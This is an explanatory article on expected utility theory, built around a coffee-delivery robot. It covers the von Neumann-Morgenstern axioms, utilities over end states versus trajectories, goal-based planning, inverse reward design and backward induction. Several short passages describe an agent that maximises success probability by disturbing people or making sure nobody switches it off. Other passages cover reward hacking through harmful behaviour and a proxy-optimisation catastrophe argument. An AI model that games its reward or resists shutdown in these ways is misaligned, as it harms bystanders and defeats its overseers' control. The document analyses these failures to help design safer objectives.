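# How utilities over final outcomes rank plans and determine an agent's behaviour

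## What is ranked when plans are ranked by their outcomes?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its actions will lead to. An agent here is anything that can weigh options and act on the result, usually a person but also a company or a delivery robot. The agent gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility. It rates each course of action by averaging these utilities, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent takes that course, and picks the course with the highest average. Frank Ramsey sketched the idea in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its best-known form in 1944. Economists, philosophers and designers of planning software have worked with it since.

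On this account, a plan is ranked only by the outcomes it may lead to, so the ranking depends on what counts as an outcome. An outcome can be an end state, meaning the condition of the world when the plan has finished (or at some fixed later time), however it came about. It can also be a trajectory, meaning the whole course of events from start to finish. The formulas look the same in both cases, but the resulting behaviour may differ. Several arguments about whether capable AI systems would gather power or resist being switched off depend on whether the system's utilities are defined over end states or trajectories.

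### Two routes to room 12

A robot must bring a cup of coffee to room 12. It may deliver the coffee cleanly, deliver it but leave a spill on the carpet, or fail to deliver it. These outcomes are end states, which describe how things stand when the robot has finished. The robot can take a fast route along a busy carpeted corridor, or a slow route over smooth tiles that is so long that its battery sometimes runs out.

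| Outcome | Utility | Probability on the fast route | Probability on the slow route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee delivered cleanly | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Coffee delivered, spill on the carpet | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Coffee not delivered | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Each column of probabilities is a lottery, the decision theorist's word for a set of outcomes with a probability for each. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

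Fast route: 0.60 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.74

Slow route: 0.80 × 1 + 0 × 0.4 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.80

So the slow route ranks higher, even though the fast route gets coffee into room 12 more often (95 times in 100, against 80). A robot with only the goal condition "the coffee is in room 12" would take the fast route. The fast route ranks lower here because the spill has a low utility. If s is that utility, the fast route is better only when 0.60 + 0.35s is greater than 0.80, which means s must be above 0.20 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.57. An owner with an old brown carpet might well put the spill at 0.6, and then the fast route would be slightly better, at 0.81 to 0.80.

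Raising the spill's utility from 0.4 to 0.6 reverses the ranking of the plans, even though clean delivery is still the best outcome and no delivery the worst. To rank plans under uncertainty, we therefore need to know which outcomes an agent prefers and by how much. Decision theorists call utilities ordinal if they give only the order of the outcomes, and cardinal if they also give the relative size of the gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates why ordinal utilities are not enough. An even chance of 2 or 4 averages 3, more than the 2.5 average of an even chance of 0 or 5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so it now ranks above the first.

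### From plan to lottery to number

The whole subject rests on a short chain. A plan yields a lottery over outcomes, the utility function turns the lottery into a number, and the numbers rank the plans. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, wrote the chain as one formula for automated planning. They use the word chronicle for a complete description of the world over time, in other words a trajectory, and define the expected utility of a plan P as

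EU(P) = Σ U(c) · P(c | P)

where the sum runs over all chronicles c, U(c) is the utility of a chronicle, and P(c | P) is the probability that carrying out the plan produces it.

The utilities in that product express what the agent wants, and the probabilities express its beliefs about how the world works, which may be wrong. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's version, the probabilities are given as part of the lottery, as they are in roulette, but this is rare outside casinos. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit may have good weather statistics, but she still has to judge how far they apply to this peak on this day. In 1954, Leonard Savage dealt with such cases by deriving both the probabilities and the utilities from the agent's preferences, using a longer list of axioms. The formula is the same, except that the agent's own degrees of belief replace the known odds.

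An agent with a harmless goal can still cause harm if its map of the world is wrong. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a pizza drone whose map labels a highway as the delivery address. The drone will set the pizza down in traffic, and no change to its utilities would correct the map.

"Take the fast route" is a plan in the strict sense, a course of action that the agent fixes in advance. Most agents can do better by following a policy, which specifies what the agent does in every situation it may meet, because they learn things on the way. Suppose the corridor is crowded half the time, and the robot can look down it before choosing a route. When the corridor is clear, the fast route gives clean delivery with probability 0.90, a spill with 0.05 and no delivery with 0.05. When it is crowded, the probabilities are 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05. Averaging the two cases gives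 the numbers in the table. The fast route therefore has an expected utility of 0.92 when the corridor is clear and 0.56 when it is crowded, while the slow route has 0.80 in both cases. The policy "look first, go fast if the corridor is clear, otherwise go slowly" has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.86, which is better than either fixed plan.

An agent ranks policies the same way it ranks plans. In Levine's notation, a policy π gives each possible next action a probability based on the history so far, which is everything the agent has seen and done. Together with a model of the world, the policy determines the probability of every trajectory τ. To calculate it, one multiplies, for each step, the chance of what the agent observes, the chance that the policy picks the action taken, and the chance that the world then moves to the next state in the trajectory. The agent prefers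 the policy with the highest average of u(τ) under those probabilities. In principle this is a small step up from two routes and three outcomes, but the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the number of steps, and Levine considers the assumption that an agent could search through them all a serious drawback of the classical picture.

### The four axioms

We have not yet explained where the spill's utility of 0.4 comes from. Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, proposed measuring utilities with lotteries. We assign clean delivery a utility of 1 and no delivery a utility of 0, then ask the robot's owner to choose between a guaranteed spill and a gamble that gives clean delivery with probability p and no delivery otherwise. She prefers the gamble at p = 0.9 and the spill at p = 0.1, and is indifferent at some value in between. If that value is 0.4, the utility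 of the spill is 0.4.

This assumes that she judges gambles by their expected utility, which is what we want to show. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts with only an agent's preferences between lotteries, and gives the conditions under which there are utilities whose expected values rank the lotteries as the agent does. Below, an agent "weakly prefers" A to B when it likes A at least as much as B.

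- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers one of them to the other. It may be indifferent, but it may not be without an opinion. *Axioms of rationality*, part of a textbook on planning, has the gloss "You must be able to make up your mind."
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers A to B, and B to C, then it weakly prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, there is some mixture of A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B.
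- Independence: the agent weakly prefers A to B if and only if it weakly prefers a mixture of A and C to a mixture of B and C in the same proportions, whatever C is.

Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them, however small, would be worth taking for a modest gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that most people who feel they would never risk their lives for ten dollars would still cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death.

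*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates independence with a choice between two coins that are weighted the same way. The first gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails; the second gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Since both coins give chocolate on tails, the chocolate should not affect the choice. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should therefore prefer the first coin, however the coins are weighted.

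The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. (A technical assumption goes with this: a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries counts as the simple lottery one gets by multiplying out the probabilities.)

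The coffee example shows why it works. Continuity implies that some gamble between clean delivery and no delivery is exactly as good to the owner as a spill. For this owner, it is the gamble with a 0.4 chance of clean delivery. Independence implies that this gamble can replace the spill in the fast route without making the route better or worse. The fast route's 0.35 chance of a spill then becomes an extra 0.14 chance of clean delivery and an extra 0.21 chance of none, so the route is as good as a gamble with a 0.74 chance of clean delivery and a 0.26 chance of none. The slow route is already a gamble between these two outcomes, and it ranks higher because its chance of clean delivery is 0.80. On this scale, a plan's expected utility is the probability of the best outcome in an equally good gamble between the best and worst outcomes.

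The numbers are unique only up to scale and zero point. If u represents an agent's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Multiplying the coffee utilities by 10 and adding 5 gives 15, 9 and 5. The routes then score 12.4 and 13 instead of 0.74 and 0.80, and the slow one is still ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this with Celsius and Fahrenheit, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures. The relative sizes of the gaps stay the same, so a spill is 40 per cent of the way from no delivery to clean delivery on either scale. Because the scale and zero point are arbitrary, a utility of 9 has no meaning by itself, and utilities cannot show how strongly one agent feels compared with another, even where the two rank every lottery alike.

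### What the theorem does not settle

People sometimes read the theorem as advice on what to want. It is a result about representation: preferences with a certain structure can be written as the maximisation of an average. Take a robot that gives a spilled coffee utility 1 and the other two outcomes 0. It will choose the fast route, with an expected utility of 0.35 against nothing for the slow one, and it satisfies all four axioms as well as any tidy robot does. The theory constrains how preferences fit together and leaves their content alone. (Whether a competent agent has to satisfy the axioms in the first place is a further dispute.)

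It is also unclear whether, or how closely, utilities describe what goes on inside an agent. Some decision theorists hold that utility corresponds to something real, such as the strength of a desire. Others, including many economists, treat it only as a convenient summary of preferences. The mathematics is compatible with both views. The theorem derives utilities from preferences, whereas an engineer who writes a utility function into a planner specifies the utilities first, and the preferences follow from them. When an observer fits a utility function to a system that somebody else built, the fit alone does not establish that the system contains any such numbers or computes any averages.

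The theorem also does not fix what the outcomes are, as a puzzle described by the economist Maurice Allais in 1953 illustrates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version uses a hundred numbered tickets and two separate choices. The first is between $2400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2500 on 33 tickets, $2400 on 66 and nothing on one. The second is between a gamble that pays $2400 on 34 tickets and one that pays $2500 on 33, each paying nothing on the rest. Many people take the certain $2400 in the first choice and the $2500 gamble in the second.

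No utility function on money fits both answers. If the utility of $0 is set at 0, the first answer implies that 0.34 × u($2400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2500), and the second implies the reverse. The two choices differ only in the amount that 66 of the tickets pay. Within each choice that amount is the same under both options, so by independence it should not affect which option is preferred.

A common explanation of the first answer is that people would feel awful if they got nothing after turning down a certain $2400. But if that is what they mind, "$0" leaves out part of the outcome. "$0 after turning down a certain $2400" is a different outcome from plain "$0" and can have a lower utility, which removes the contradiction. It is debatable whether this saves the axiom or just stops it from ruling anything out. Either way, whether a set of choices fits a utility function can depend on how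 finely the outcomes are described.

### End states and trajectories

The same question arises about the robot's route. Suppose that on the tiled route the robot sometimes spills coffee on the floor, wipes it up, goes back for a refill and then arrives with a full cup. A run with a spill and a run without one both end with a full cup in room 12 and no stain anywhere, and they differ only in what happens along the way.

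A utility function on these end states has to give both runs the same number, 1, but a utility function on trajectories can give them different numbers. Suppose the slow route's 0.80 chance of clean delivery is made up of a 0.50 chance of an uneventful run and a 0.30 chance of a run with a spill that gets wiped up, and the owner, who dislikes wet tiles, gives the second kind of run 0.7. The slow route is then worth 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.7 = 0.71, which is less than the fast route's 0.74, since spills on the fast route soak into the carpet and are never wiped up. Any utility below 0.8 for the wiped-up run would put the fast route ahead. The probabilities and the owner's view of the three original endings are unchanged.

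Trajectories are the more general choice. Any utility function v on end states gives a utility function on trajectories, which assigns each trajectory the value v gives its last state. But not every utility function on trajectories comes from one on end states, as the wet tiles example shows. Haddawy and Hanks define utility on whole chronicles partly because the final state may not record how long a plan takes or what it uses up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on rivals to expected utility, most decision theorists now use a still broader definition of a consequence, which includes any fact about the agent's situation that matters to the agent.

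Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to all of these, since it needs only a set of things to hold lotteries over. Levine states it for a finite set of outcomes and offers the set of trajectories as an example. Bowling and colleagues state it for histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. A history differs slightly from Levine's trajectory, which includes states of the world that the agent never sees. If the robot fails to notice a spill, the spill is part of the trajectory but does not change the robot's history, so preferences over that history could not take the spill into account.

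Bowling and colleagues also allow for agents that never finish, and so have no obvious final outcome. They compare two policies by the lotteries over histories of length n that each would produce, and count one policy as at least as good as the other if the agent weakly prefers its lottery for every n from some length onwards. A further axiom is needed to break a utility on histories into rewards, which are numbers that arrive step by step and add up.

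The sharpness of the distinction between end states and trajectories depends on how end states are described. A complete physical account of the building at noon would include a damp cloth, an emptier coffee pot and the memories of anyone who watched the robot mopping. A utility function over end states described in that much detail could assign the two runs different utilities, and could penalise the wet tiles by penalising the damp cloth. So the claim that an agent cares only about end states has little content until somebody specifies what the description of an end state includes.

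## How does a stated goal become a utility function?

The coffee robot's owner assigned utilities to outcomes by comparing gambles, but people seldom give instructions that way. They ask for coffee in room 12, which is a goal condition that an end state either satisfies or doesn't. Planning software has traditionally worked from goal conditions too. A classical planner takes a description of the world, a goal condition and a list of operators (the available actions and their effects), then searches for a sequence of operators that makes the condition true. It treats all such sequences as equally good, regardless of how long they take or what side effects they have.

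Haddawy and Hanks call this simple goal satisfaction. To find out how common it was, they surveyed the 1992, 1994 and 1996 proceedings of the AI Planning Systems conferences, where 67 papers presented a planning algorithm and made clear what counted as success. Of these, 55 used simple goal satisfaction. Eight of the other twelve used the richer kind of goal that Haddawy and Hanks were proposing.

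Goal conditions are popular partly because they make planning easier. A planner can work backwards from a condition such as "the coffee is in room 12". It looks for an action that would make the condition true, such as putting a cup down in room 12. It then looks for a way to meet that action's requirements, such as being in room 12 with a full cup, and continues until it reaches the current situation. An arbitrary utility function over trajectories gives the planner no condition to work backwards from. In the worst case, the planner can only list complete plans, work out all their possible outcomes and compare the scores, with no information about how to improve a bad plan.

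### When the likeliest success is the best plan

Classical planners usually assume that actions always work. Where actions can fail, a natural extension is to choose the plan most likely to achieve the goal. *General agents contain world models* (2025) still uses this standard, defining an optimal agent for a given set of goals as one that maximises the probability of achieving each of them. Haddawy and Hanks found that maximising the probability of a goal amounts to maximising expected utility only if the utility function takes just two values, a high one for every outcome in which the goal holds at the end and a low one for all the rest.

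One direction takes a single line. Call the high value h, the low value l and the goal G. Then

EU(P) = h · P(G | P) + l · (1 − P(G | P)) = l + (h − l) · P(G | P)

and since h is greater than l, this rises and falls with the probability of success. Both standards put all plans in the same order.

The two routes to room 12 illustrate the other direction. The fast one is more likely to deliver the coffee (0.95 against 0.80) but has the lower expected utility (0.74 against 0.80), because a delivery with a spill still meets the goal condition but is worth less to the owner than a clean one.

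Probability of success and expected utility can rank one pair of plans the same way by chance, but they will rank some other pair differently. If a spill has utility 0.6, the fast route scores higher than the slow route on both measures. But a third route, on which the robot always arrives and always spills, has a success probability of 1 and an expected utility of 0.6, while the slow route has 0.80 for both. A similar pair exists for any spill utility s below 1. One plan always ends in a spill, and the other delivers cleanly with some probability p between s and 1 and otherwise fails. The first plan has the higher probability of success (1 against p) but the lower expected utility (s against p).

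Differences among failures cause the same problem. If the owner would much rather have the cup left in the kitchen than smashed in the lift, she will prefer a plan that certainly leaves it in the kitchen to one that smashes it 999 times in 1,000 and delivers it once. The goal condition ranks the second plan higher because only that plan can deliver the cup. So the two standards agree on every possible pair of plans only if all successes have one utility and all failures another.

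### Deadlines, half-successes and fuel

Much of what people want from a plan does not fit into two values. They want the delivery by noon, though slightly late will do. They want the room kept between 65 and 75 degrees all day. If somebody has borrowed one of three library books, they want the other two anyway, and they would rather not burn a tank of fuel on the errand. Haddawy and Hanks built a utility function with room for all of this and with recognisable goals still in it. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

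U(c) = k₁U₁(c) + … + kₙUₙ(c) + kᵣUᵣ(c)

Here c is a trajectory, each of the n goals has its own utility, and the last term covers resources such as fuel, time and money. The weights set the rate at which the agent may sacrifice part of one goal to do better on another. For example, a delivery with weight 0.4 counts twice as much as an errand with weight 0.2.

A formula like this requires that the agent's preferences among gambles on one goal not depend on how the other goals turn out. If that holds for every group of goals, their utilities combine through sums and products. Simply adding the utilities requires a stronger condition, that the agent's preferences depend only on the separate probabilities for each goal and not on whether successes on different goals tend to occur together. "Have the truck fuelled and loaded by seven" breaks both conditions, because a loaded truck with an empty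 tank is useless. Treating fuelling and loading as parts of a single goal solves the problem.

A practical conflict between goals can easily be mistaken for a violation. Suppose the owner wants the truck at the depot by noon and also wants it clean, but the only road to the depot is muddy. The truck cannot be both, but this belongs in the probabilities because it is a fact about the road. She may still value a clean truck just as much wherever it is.

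Partial success at a single goal gets its own utility. If the task is to put block B on a red block, the outcome might have utility 1 if B is on a red block, 0.7 if B is on a block of another colour, and 0 if B is on nothing.

Deadlines need a little more work. The model separates what the agent should achieve from when, and weights each moment:

U(c) = Σ kᵢ · u(aᵢ)

where aᵢ is what the agent achieves at time i. In the main example a farm must deliver up to four tons of tomatoes. The deadline is 240 minutes away, and deliveries lose all value 40 minutes after that. The weights come from the same sort of question that fixed the utility of the spill. The decision maker compares a small delivery in the first minute only with a gamble between that same delivery in every minute and no delivery at all. His answers give weights that fall in a straight line, from 40/820 for the first minute to 1/820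 for the fortieth. Each ton delivered at a given moment adds the same amount of utility, so that u(a) = 10a.

Two plans can both deliver exactly two tons and still differ in expected utility. One plan has a 0.5 chance of delivering both tons in the first minute and a 0.5 chance of delivering one ton in each of the first two minutes. The other has a 0.4 chance of delivering both in the first minute and a 0.6 chance of delivering both in the second. Their expected utilities are 39.75/41 and 39.4/41, so the first plan is slightly better. A planner whose only goal was "two tons delivered" would have no reason to prefer either plan.

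Maintenance goals, such as keeping the room warm from nine to five, work similarly. The utility is the sum of the values of each stretch of time, and each value depends on the temperature and how long it lasted. For both kinds of goal, the utility function ranks trajectories rather than end states, because a thermometer reading at five o'clock does not show whether the morning was cold.

The model keeps the goals separate so that a planner can still use them. DRIPS, one of the two planning systems in the paper, starts from outlines such as "make two deliveries". For each outline, it calculates a range that contains the expected utility of every plan that fits it, and it drops the outline if the top of that range is below the bottom of another outline's range. In a tomato-delivery problem with 41 possible plans and a utility function that included fuel, U = U_G + 0.02Uᵣ, DRIPS had to calculate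 the expected utility of only 12 plans. It chose two trips over the mountain road in a closed truck. In a medical problem with more than 6,000 plans, it eliminated 89 per cent of them.

Haddawy and Hanks call this evidence preliminary, and they concede that whether the independence assumptions are reasonable depends on the person and the problem. How to obtain the numbers is also still a research topic. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a procedure for non-experts that starts from a task in ordinary language. The user first breaks the task down into basic objectives and finds measurable variables for them. The procedure then selects a subset of these variables to reward. To set the weights, the user repeatedly chooses between two options, and weights that conflict with those choices are ruled out. The result is again a weighted sum, now fitted to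 the user's ranking of trajectories.

### How likely is likely enough?

With a two-valued utility, where success is worth 1 and failure 0, the difference in expected utility between two plans is exactly the difference in their chances of success. This matters more as agents become more capable. Suppose the robot has a 0.95 chance of delivering the coffee, and could raise it to 0.951 by sounding its alarm until everybody leaves the corridor. It would sound the alarm for that gain of 0.001, because the annoyance is not part of the goal condition and so does not affect the utility. It would do the same for a gain of one in a billion, even if it had to do something much worse than sound an alarm. Haddawy and Hanks describe simple goal satisfaction as a possible model for agents that must reach their goals "at all costs".

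The classical planner stops at the first plan that provably works. The plan may be terrible, but the planner has no reason to make it any more certain. An agent that maximises the probability of success has no such stopping point if that probability never quite reaches 1. Even with the cup on the desk, the robot's camera might be faulty, or somebody might take the cup away before the plan ends. Another check could always raise the probability a little, and so could making sure that nobody switches the robot off.

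Limiting the quantity does not help either. In the tomato example, the farm needs only four tons, so the model counts only the first four tons. The agent then gains nothing by delivering a fifth ton, but it still has a reason to make delivery of the fourth more certain.

One could instead set a target for the probability itself. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) favours this for AI agents that put too much effort into easy tasks. It proposes that they use as little effort as possible while meeting a reliability target, and it measures waste by comparing the effort an agent used with the least that would have sufficed. A target defines how much reliability is enough, but the rule breaks the independence axiom. With a target of 0.90, let plan A succeed with probability 0.90 and take 2 units of effort, and let plan B succeed with probability 0.89 and take none. The rule selects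 A, since B misses the target. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether a colleague delivers the coffee, with no effort from the robot, or the robot carries out its plan. The probability of success rises to 0.95 with A and 0.945 with B. Both meet the target, so the rule selects B because it takes less effort. The colleague's help is the same whichever plan the robot chooses, so by independence it should not have changed the choice.

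Expected utility theory allows a utility function to include a penalty term, and the coffee utilities already contain one. Let G be 1 if the coffee is in room 12 and 0 otherwise, and let S be 1 if the carpet has a stain and 0 otherwise. Then U = G − 0.6S gives the three outcomes their original utilities of 1, 0.4 and 0.

To account for the alarm, the owner can subtract a further amount k for every person it disturbs. If there are 30 people in the corridor, the alarm is worth sounding only when 30k is less than the 0.001 it adds to the chance of delivery. An owner who would accept one extra failure in 10,000 deliveries to spare one person the noise has a k of 0.0001. The disturbance then lowers utility by 0.003, which is more than the 0.001 gained, so the robot leaves the alarm off. If the alarm raised the chance of delivery by 0.05, the robot would sound it, and would be right to by the owner's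 own trade-off. But if the robot could gain the same 0.001 by wedging open a fire door, it would do so, because nobody has put fire doors in the utility function.

### Reading a reward as evidence

A designer cannot list everything that matters, and some of what matters is hard to measure. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* gives two examples, judging teachers by their students' ratings and judging the risk of reoffending by rearrests. An agent that maximises a measure like these may do little to improve what the measure stands for. Researchers distinguish the proxy, which is the objective somebody wrote down, from the true objective, which would express what they wanted.

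In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot should treat the reward function it is given as evidence about the true objective. In their example, an engineer, Alice, writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. She tests it on maps with only dirt and grass, and adjusts the rewards until the robot avoids grass where it can. She does not think of lava, so a robot that takes her rewards literally may drive through it. But a reward function that penalised lava would have done just as well in her tests, so the rewards she wrote are no evidence that she does not mind lava.

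To make this precise, describe each trajectory ξ by a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on grass, on dirt and on lava. The reward for a trajectory is w · φ(ξ), which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Alice writes the proxy weights w̃, while her true weights are w\*. The method assumes that she is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour in the training environment M̃ that is good by her true weights:

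P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w\* · φ̃)

Here φ̃ stands for the average features of the robot's behaviour when it follows w̃ in training. The number β expresses how good a designer Alice is. At zero she picks rewards at random, and the higher it is, the closer she comes to picking the best. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that some candidate w is what she really wanted:

P(w\* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

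P(w) is the candidate's probability before the robot sees the proxy. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy Alice could have written, so a candidate becomes more probable only if it assigns more utility to the behaviour her actual proxy leads to than to the behaviour the alternatives would have led to.

Training contains no lava, so the lava feature is zero whichever proxy Alice writes, and the weight on lava changes neither the exponential nor Z(w). If lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 were equally likely beforehand, and independent of the other weights, they remain equally likely after the robot learns about grass from Alice's rewards.

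Maximising expected reward would make no use of this knowledge. Because the reward is linear in the weights, averaging it over all the candidates is the same as using the average weights. The average of −10, 0 and +10 is 0, so the robot would still drive through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot sample candidates and choose the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. Suppose the direct route crosses two lava cells, and a detour takes six extra steps, each of which lowers the reward by 1. The direct route is better by 6 on average, but in the worst case the lava lowers its reward by 20, so the robot takes the detour.

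This caution creates a problem that expected utility does not have. Adding a constant to a utility function does not change how it ranks plans, but when a robot looks for the worst of several functions, adding a constant to one of them can change which is worst. The candidates therefore need a common reference point. In a preliminary comparison, the best choice was to assign zero utility to the average features seen in training. Finding the worst candidate separately for each step also worked better than finding one for the whole trajectory, perhaps because a small sample seldom includes a single candidate that assigns low utility to every kind of terrain.

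The main test used a grid called Lavaland. Training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of each test map was lava. The test compared how often a robot using the new method entered lava with how often a robot that planned directly with the proxy did. In the easy version, where one feature indicated lava, the new method reliably avoided it. The method also handled a trap in which lava produced readings like the target's on one sensor and like grass's on another.

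In the harder version, each cell was a list of 50 numbers and no feature stood for lava. When the proxy was a linear function of those numbers, the results were about as good as in the easy version. They were worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, which also worsened the literal robot's results.

The tests used small maps and simulated designers, and the method assumed linear rewards. It also assumed that designers err at random, whereas a real designer probably keeps forgetting the same sort of thing. The robot is also cautious about anything new, so it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. They expected that asking the designer would be a better use of the robot's uncertainty.

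### What became of the idea

Two follow-up papers in 2018 proposed ways to get more evidence from the designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) had the system ask her to choose between reward functions, selecting the most informative questions. They report much better results than the original method in test environments, and their system could infer non-linear rewards from choices among linear ones. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) let designers write a separate reward for each environment, then combined these rewards by treating each as an observation of the same true reward. This could help a designer who can handle rain, crowds and stairs separately but finds it hard to cover them all in one formula.

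Work from 2026 uses similar reasoning in new settings, though it may not descend from the 2017 paper. *Robots That Know What to Ask* comes closest to asking the questions that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had hoped for, although its robot learns from demonstrations instead of written rewards. The robot requests further demonstrations aimed at features the person seems to have neglected, and it treats each set of demonstrations as strong evidence only about the features the person was attending to. For example, someone who carries a cup carefully past a laptop may have been thinking about the coffee and not the laptop.

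*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies language models that produce several answers and keep the one a learned reward model scores highest. It represents each answer as a list of numbers, and assumes that the learned reward matches the true one along some directions in the space of such lists and may be arbitrarily wrong along the rest. An unfamiliar direction corresponds to lava in the earlier example, and the remedy is again pessimism.

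*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also plans for the worst case among all true rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy. According to the paper, if a designer picks features arbitrarily from a long list of health measurements, the proxy may be almost unrelated to the true reward, and even a policy that is robust to the difference will perform badly.

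Other researchers try to produce a better proxy in the first place. *RDA* (2026) defines the task as finding a reward function that, after training, leads to behaviour that fits an instruction. A score function measures the fit, so this approach can replace a mistake in the reward with a mistake in the score function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such methods and tested 30 design choices, most of which had small or inconclusive effects on new tasks. It also reports that some of the resulting rewards led to high benchmark scores through unnatural or even harmful behaviour. That finding comes from a study with only two participants, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

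A theoretical argument suggests that better proxies may not be enough. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy defined on outcomes, which may be end states or whole trajectories. Under their conditions, a capable enough agent does worse than one that acts in complete ignorance unless the proxy contains an impractically large number of bits of information about the true reward. A designer would have to supply at least that many bits. A humanoid robot with random controls falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward might rearrange the world. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results.

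The argument depends on good outcomes being rare. It assumes that maximising a reward function chosen without information about the environment or the designer's wishes leads, on average, to something far worse than leaving things alone. It also assumes that the objective stays fixed, so it does not directly cover a robot that keeps asking its designer questions.

The cautious robot in Lavaland is a harder case. By assuming the worst candidate reward at each step, it in effect maximises a fixed reward function that gives each kind of terrain its lowest plausible value. That function depends on the training map as well as on Alice's wishes, so it contains information about which terrain is familiar. Marklund and colleagues exclude such information by assuming that, once the true reward is known, the proxy provides no further information about the environment. Lavaland's test maps were 95 per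 cent dirt and grass, so a robot that kept to familiar ground could nearly always find a way through. It would have far fewer safe routes where most of the ground was new.

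## How do utilities over endings decide the first step?

An agent has to act now, but utilities belong to outcomes that do not exist yet. Decision theorists connect the two with a decision tree, a diagram of everything that may happen, which starts at the present and branches towards the future. At a choice point, the agent picks the branch. At a chance point, the branch depends on luck, and each branch has a probability. Every path finishes at an ending, which has a utility. Backward induction, also known as folding back, starts from the endings and works back to the first choice.

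### Working back from room 12

Suppose the coffee robot passes a junction where it can see whether the corridor on the fast route is crowded, and looking doesn't change its chances on either route. The corridor is crowded half the time. To keep the tree small, we assume the robot never spills anything in a clear corridor, so the fast route then gives clean delivery with probability 0.95 and no delivery with probability 0.05. When the corridor is crowded, the fast route gives clean delivery with probability 0.25, a spill with probability 0.70 and no delivery with probability 0.05. The slow route gives clean delivery with probability 0.80, as before.

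The robot must first choose whether to head for the junction or take a service lift straight to room 12. Taking the lift results in clean delivery with probability 0.85; otherwise, the lift gets stuck.

1. Write the utilities at the endings: 1 for clean delivery, 0.4 for a spill, 0 for no delivery.
2. Average at the last chance points. The fast route is worth 0.95 when the corridor is clear and 0.25 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.53 when it is crowded. The slow route is worth 0.80 and the lift 0.85.
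3. Take the maximum at each choice point that leads to these. If the corridor is clear, the robot would go fast, for 0.95. If it is crowded, the robot would go slowly, for 0.80.
4. Average again, over what the robot may see at the junction: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.875.
5. Take the maximum at the first choice. The junction is worth 0.875 and the lift 0.85, so the robot heads for the junction.

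If the robot had to fix its whole route before leaving, it would take the lift, since the fast route is worth 0.74 on average and the slow one 0.80.

A robot with the two-valued utility, which counts any delivery as 1, would also head for the junction. It always goes fast, because the fast route has a 0.95 chance of delivery whether or not the corridor is crowded. The two robots behave differently only when the corridor is crowded, so somebody who watched them on clear days could not tell which utility function each one had.

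The procedure fits into one recurrence. Write V(n) for the value of a point n in the tree, meaning the best expected utility obtainable from there onwards. Then

V(n) = u(n) if n is an ending

V(n) = Σ p(n′ | n) · V(n′) if n is a chance point

V(n) = max V(n′) if n is a choice point

where n′ runs over the points that come directly after n, and p(n′ | n) is the probability of moving from n to n′. The agent's first action is whichever branch attains the maximum at the start.

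Any policy for the junction has an expected utility of 0.5 times the value of its choice in the clear case plus 0.5 times the value of its choice in the crowded case. Each choice affects only its own term, so the robot finds the best policy by picking the most valuable choice in each case separately.

### A thousand endings and two billion policies

The robot at the junction could have compared all four of its policies, but comparing every policy soon becomes impossible as the number of steps grows. Suppose an agent takes one of two actions and then makes one of two observations, five times over. The tree has 4⁵ = 1,024 endings. A deterministic policy specifies an action for every sequence of observations the agent may have made so far. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 such sequences, so there are 2³¹ policies, or about 2.1 billion. Backward induction needs only 682 averages and 341 comparisons.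 A sixth step would raise the number of endings to 4,096 and the number of policies to about nine quintillion.

The tree still quadruples in size with each step, so planners also merge some of its points. If several histories leave the robot in the same place, with the same time left and the same prospects, it needs to calculate the value of that situation only once. In a building with 50 possible positions and five steps to go, it has to calculate at most 250 values, apart from the utilities of the endings.

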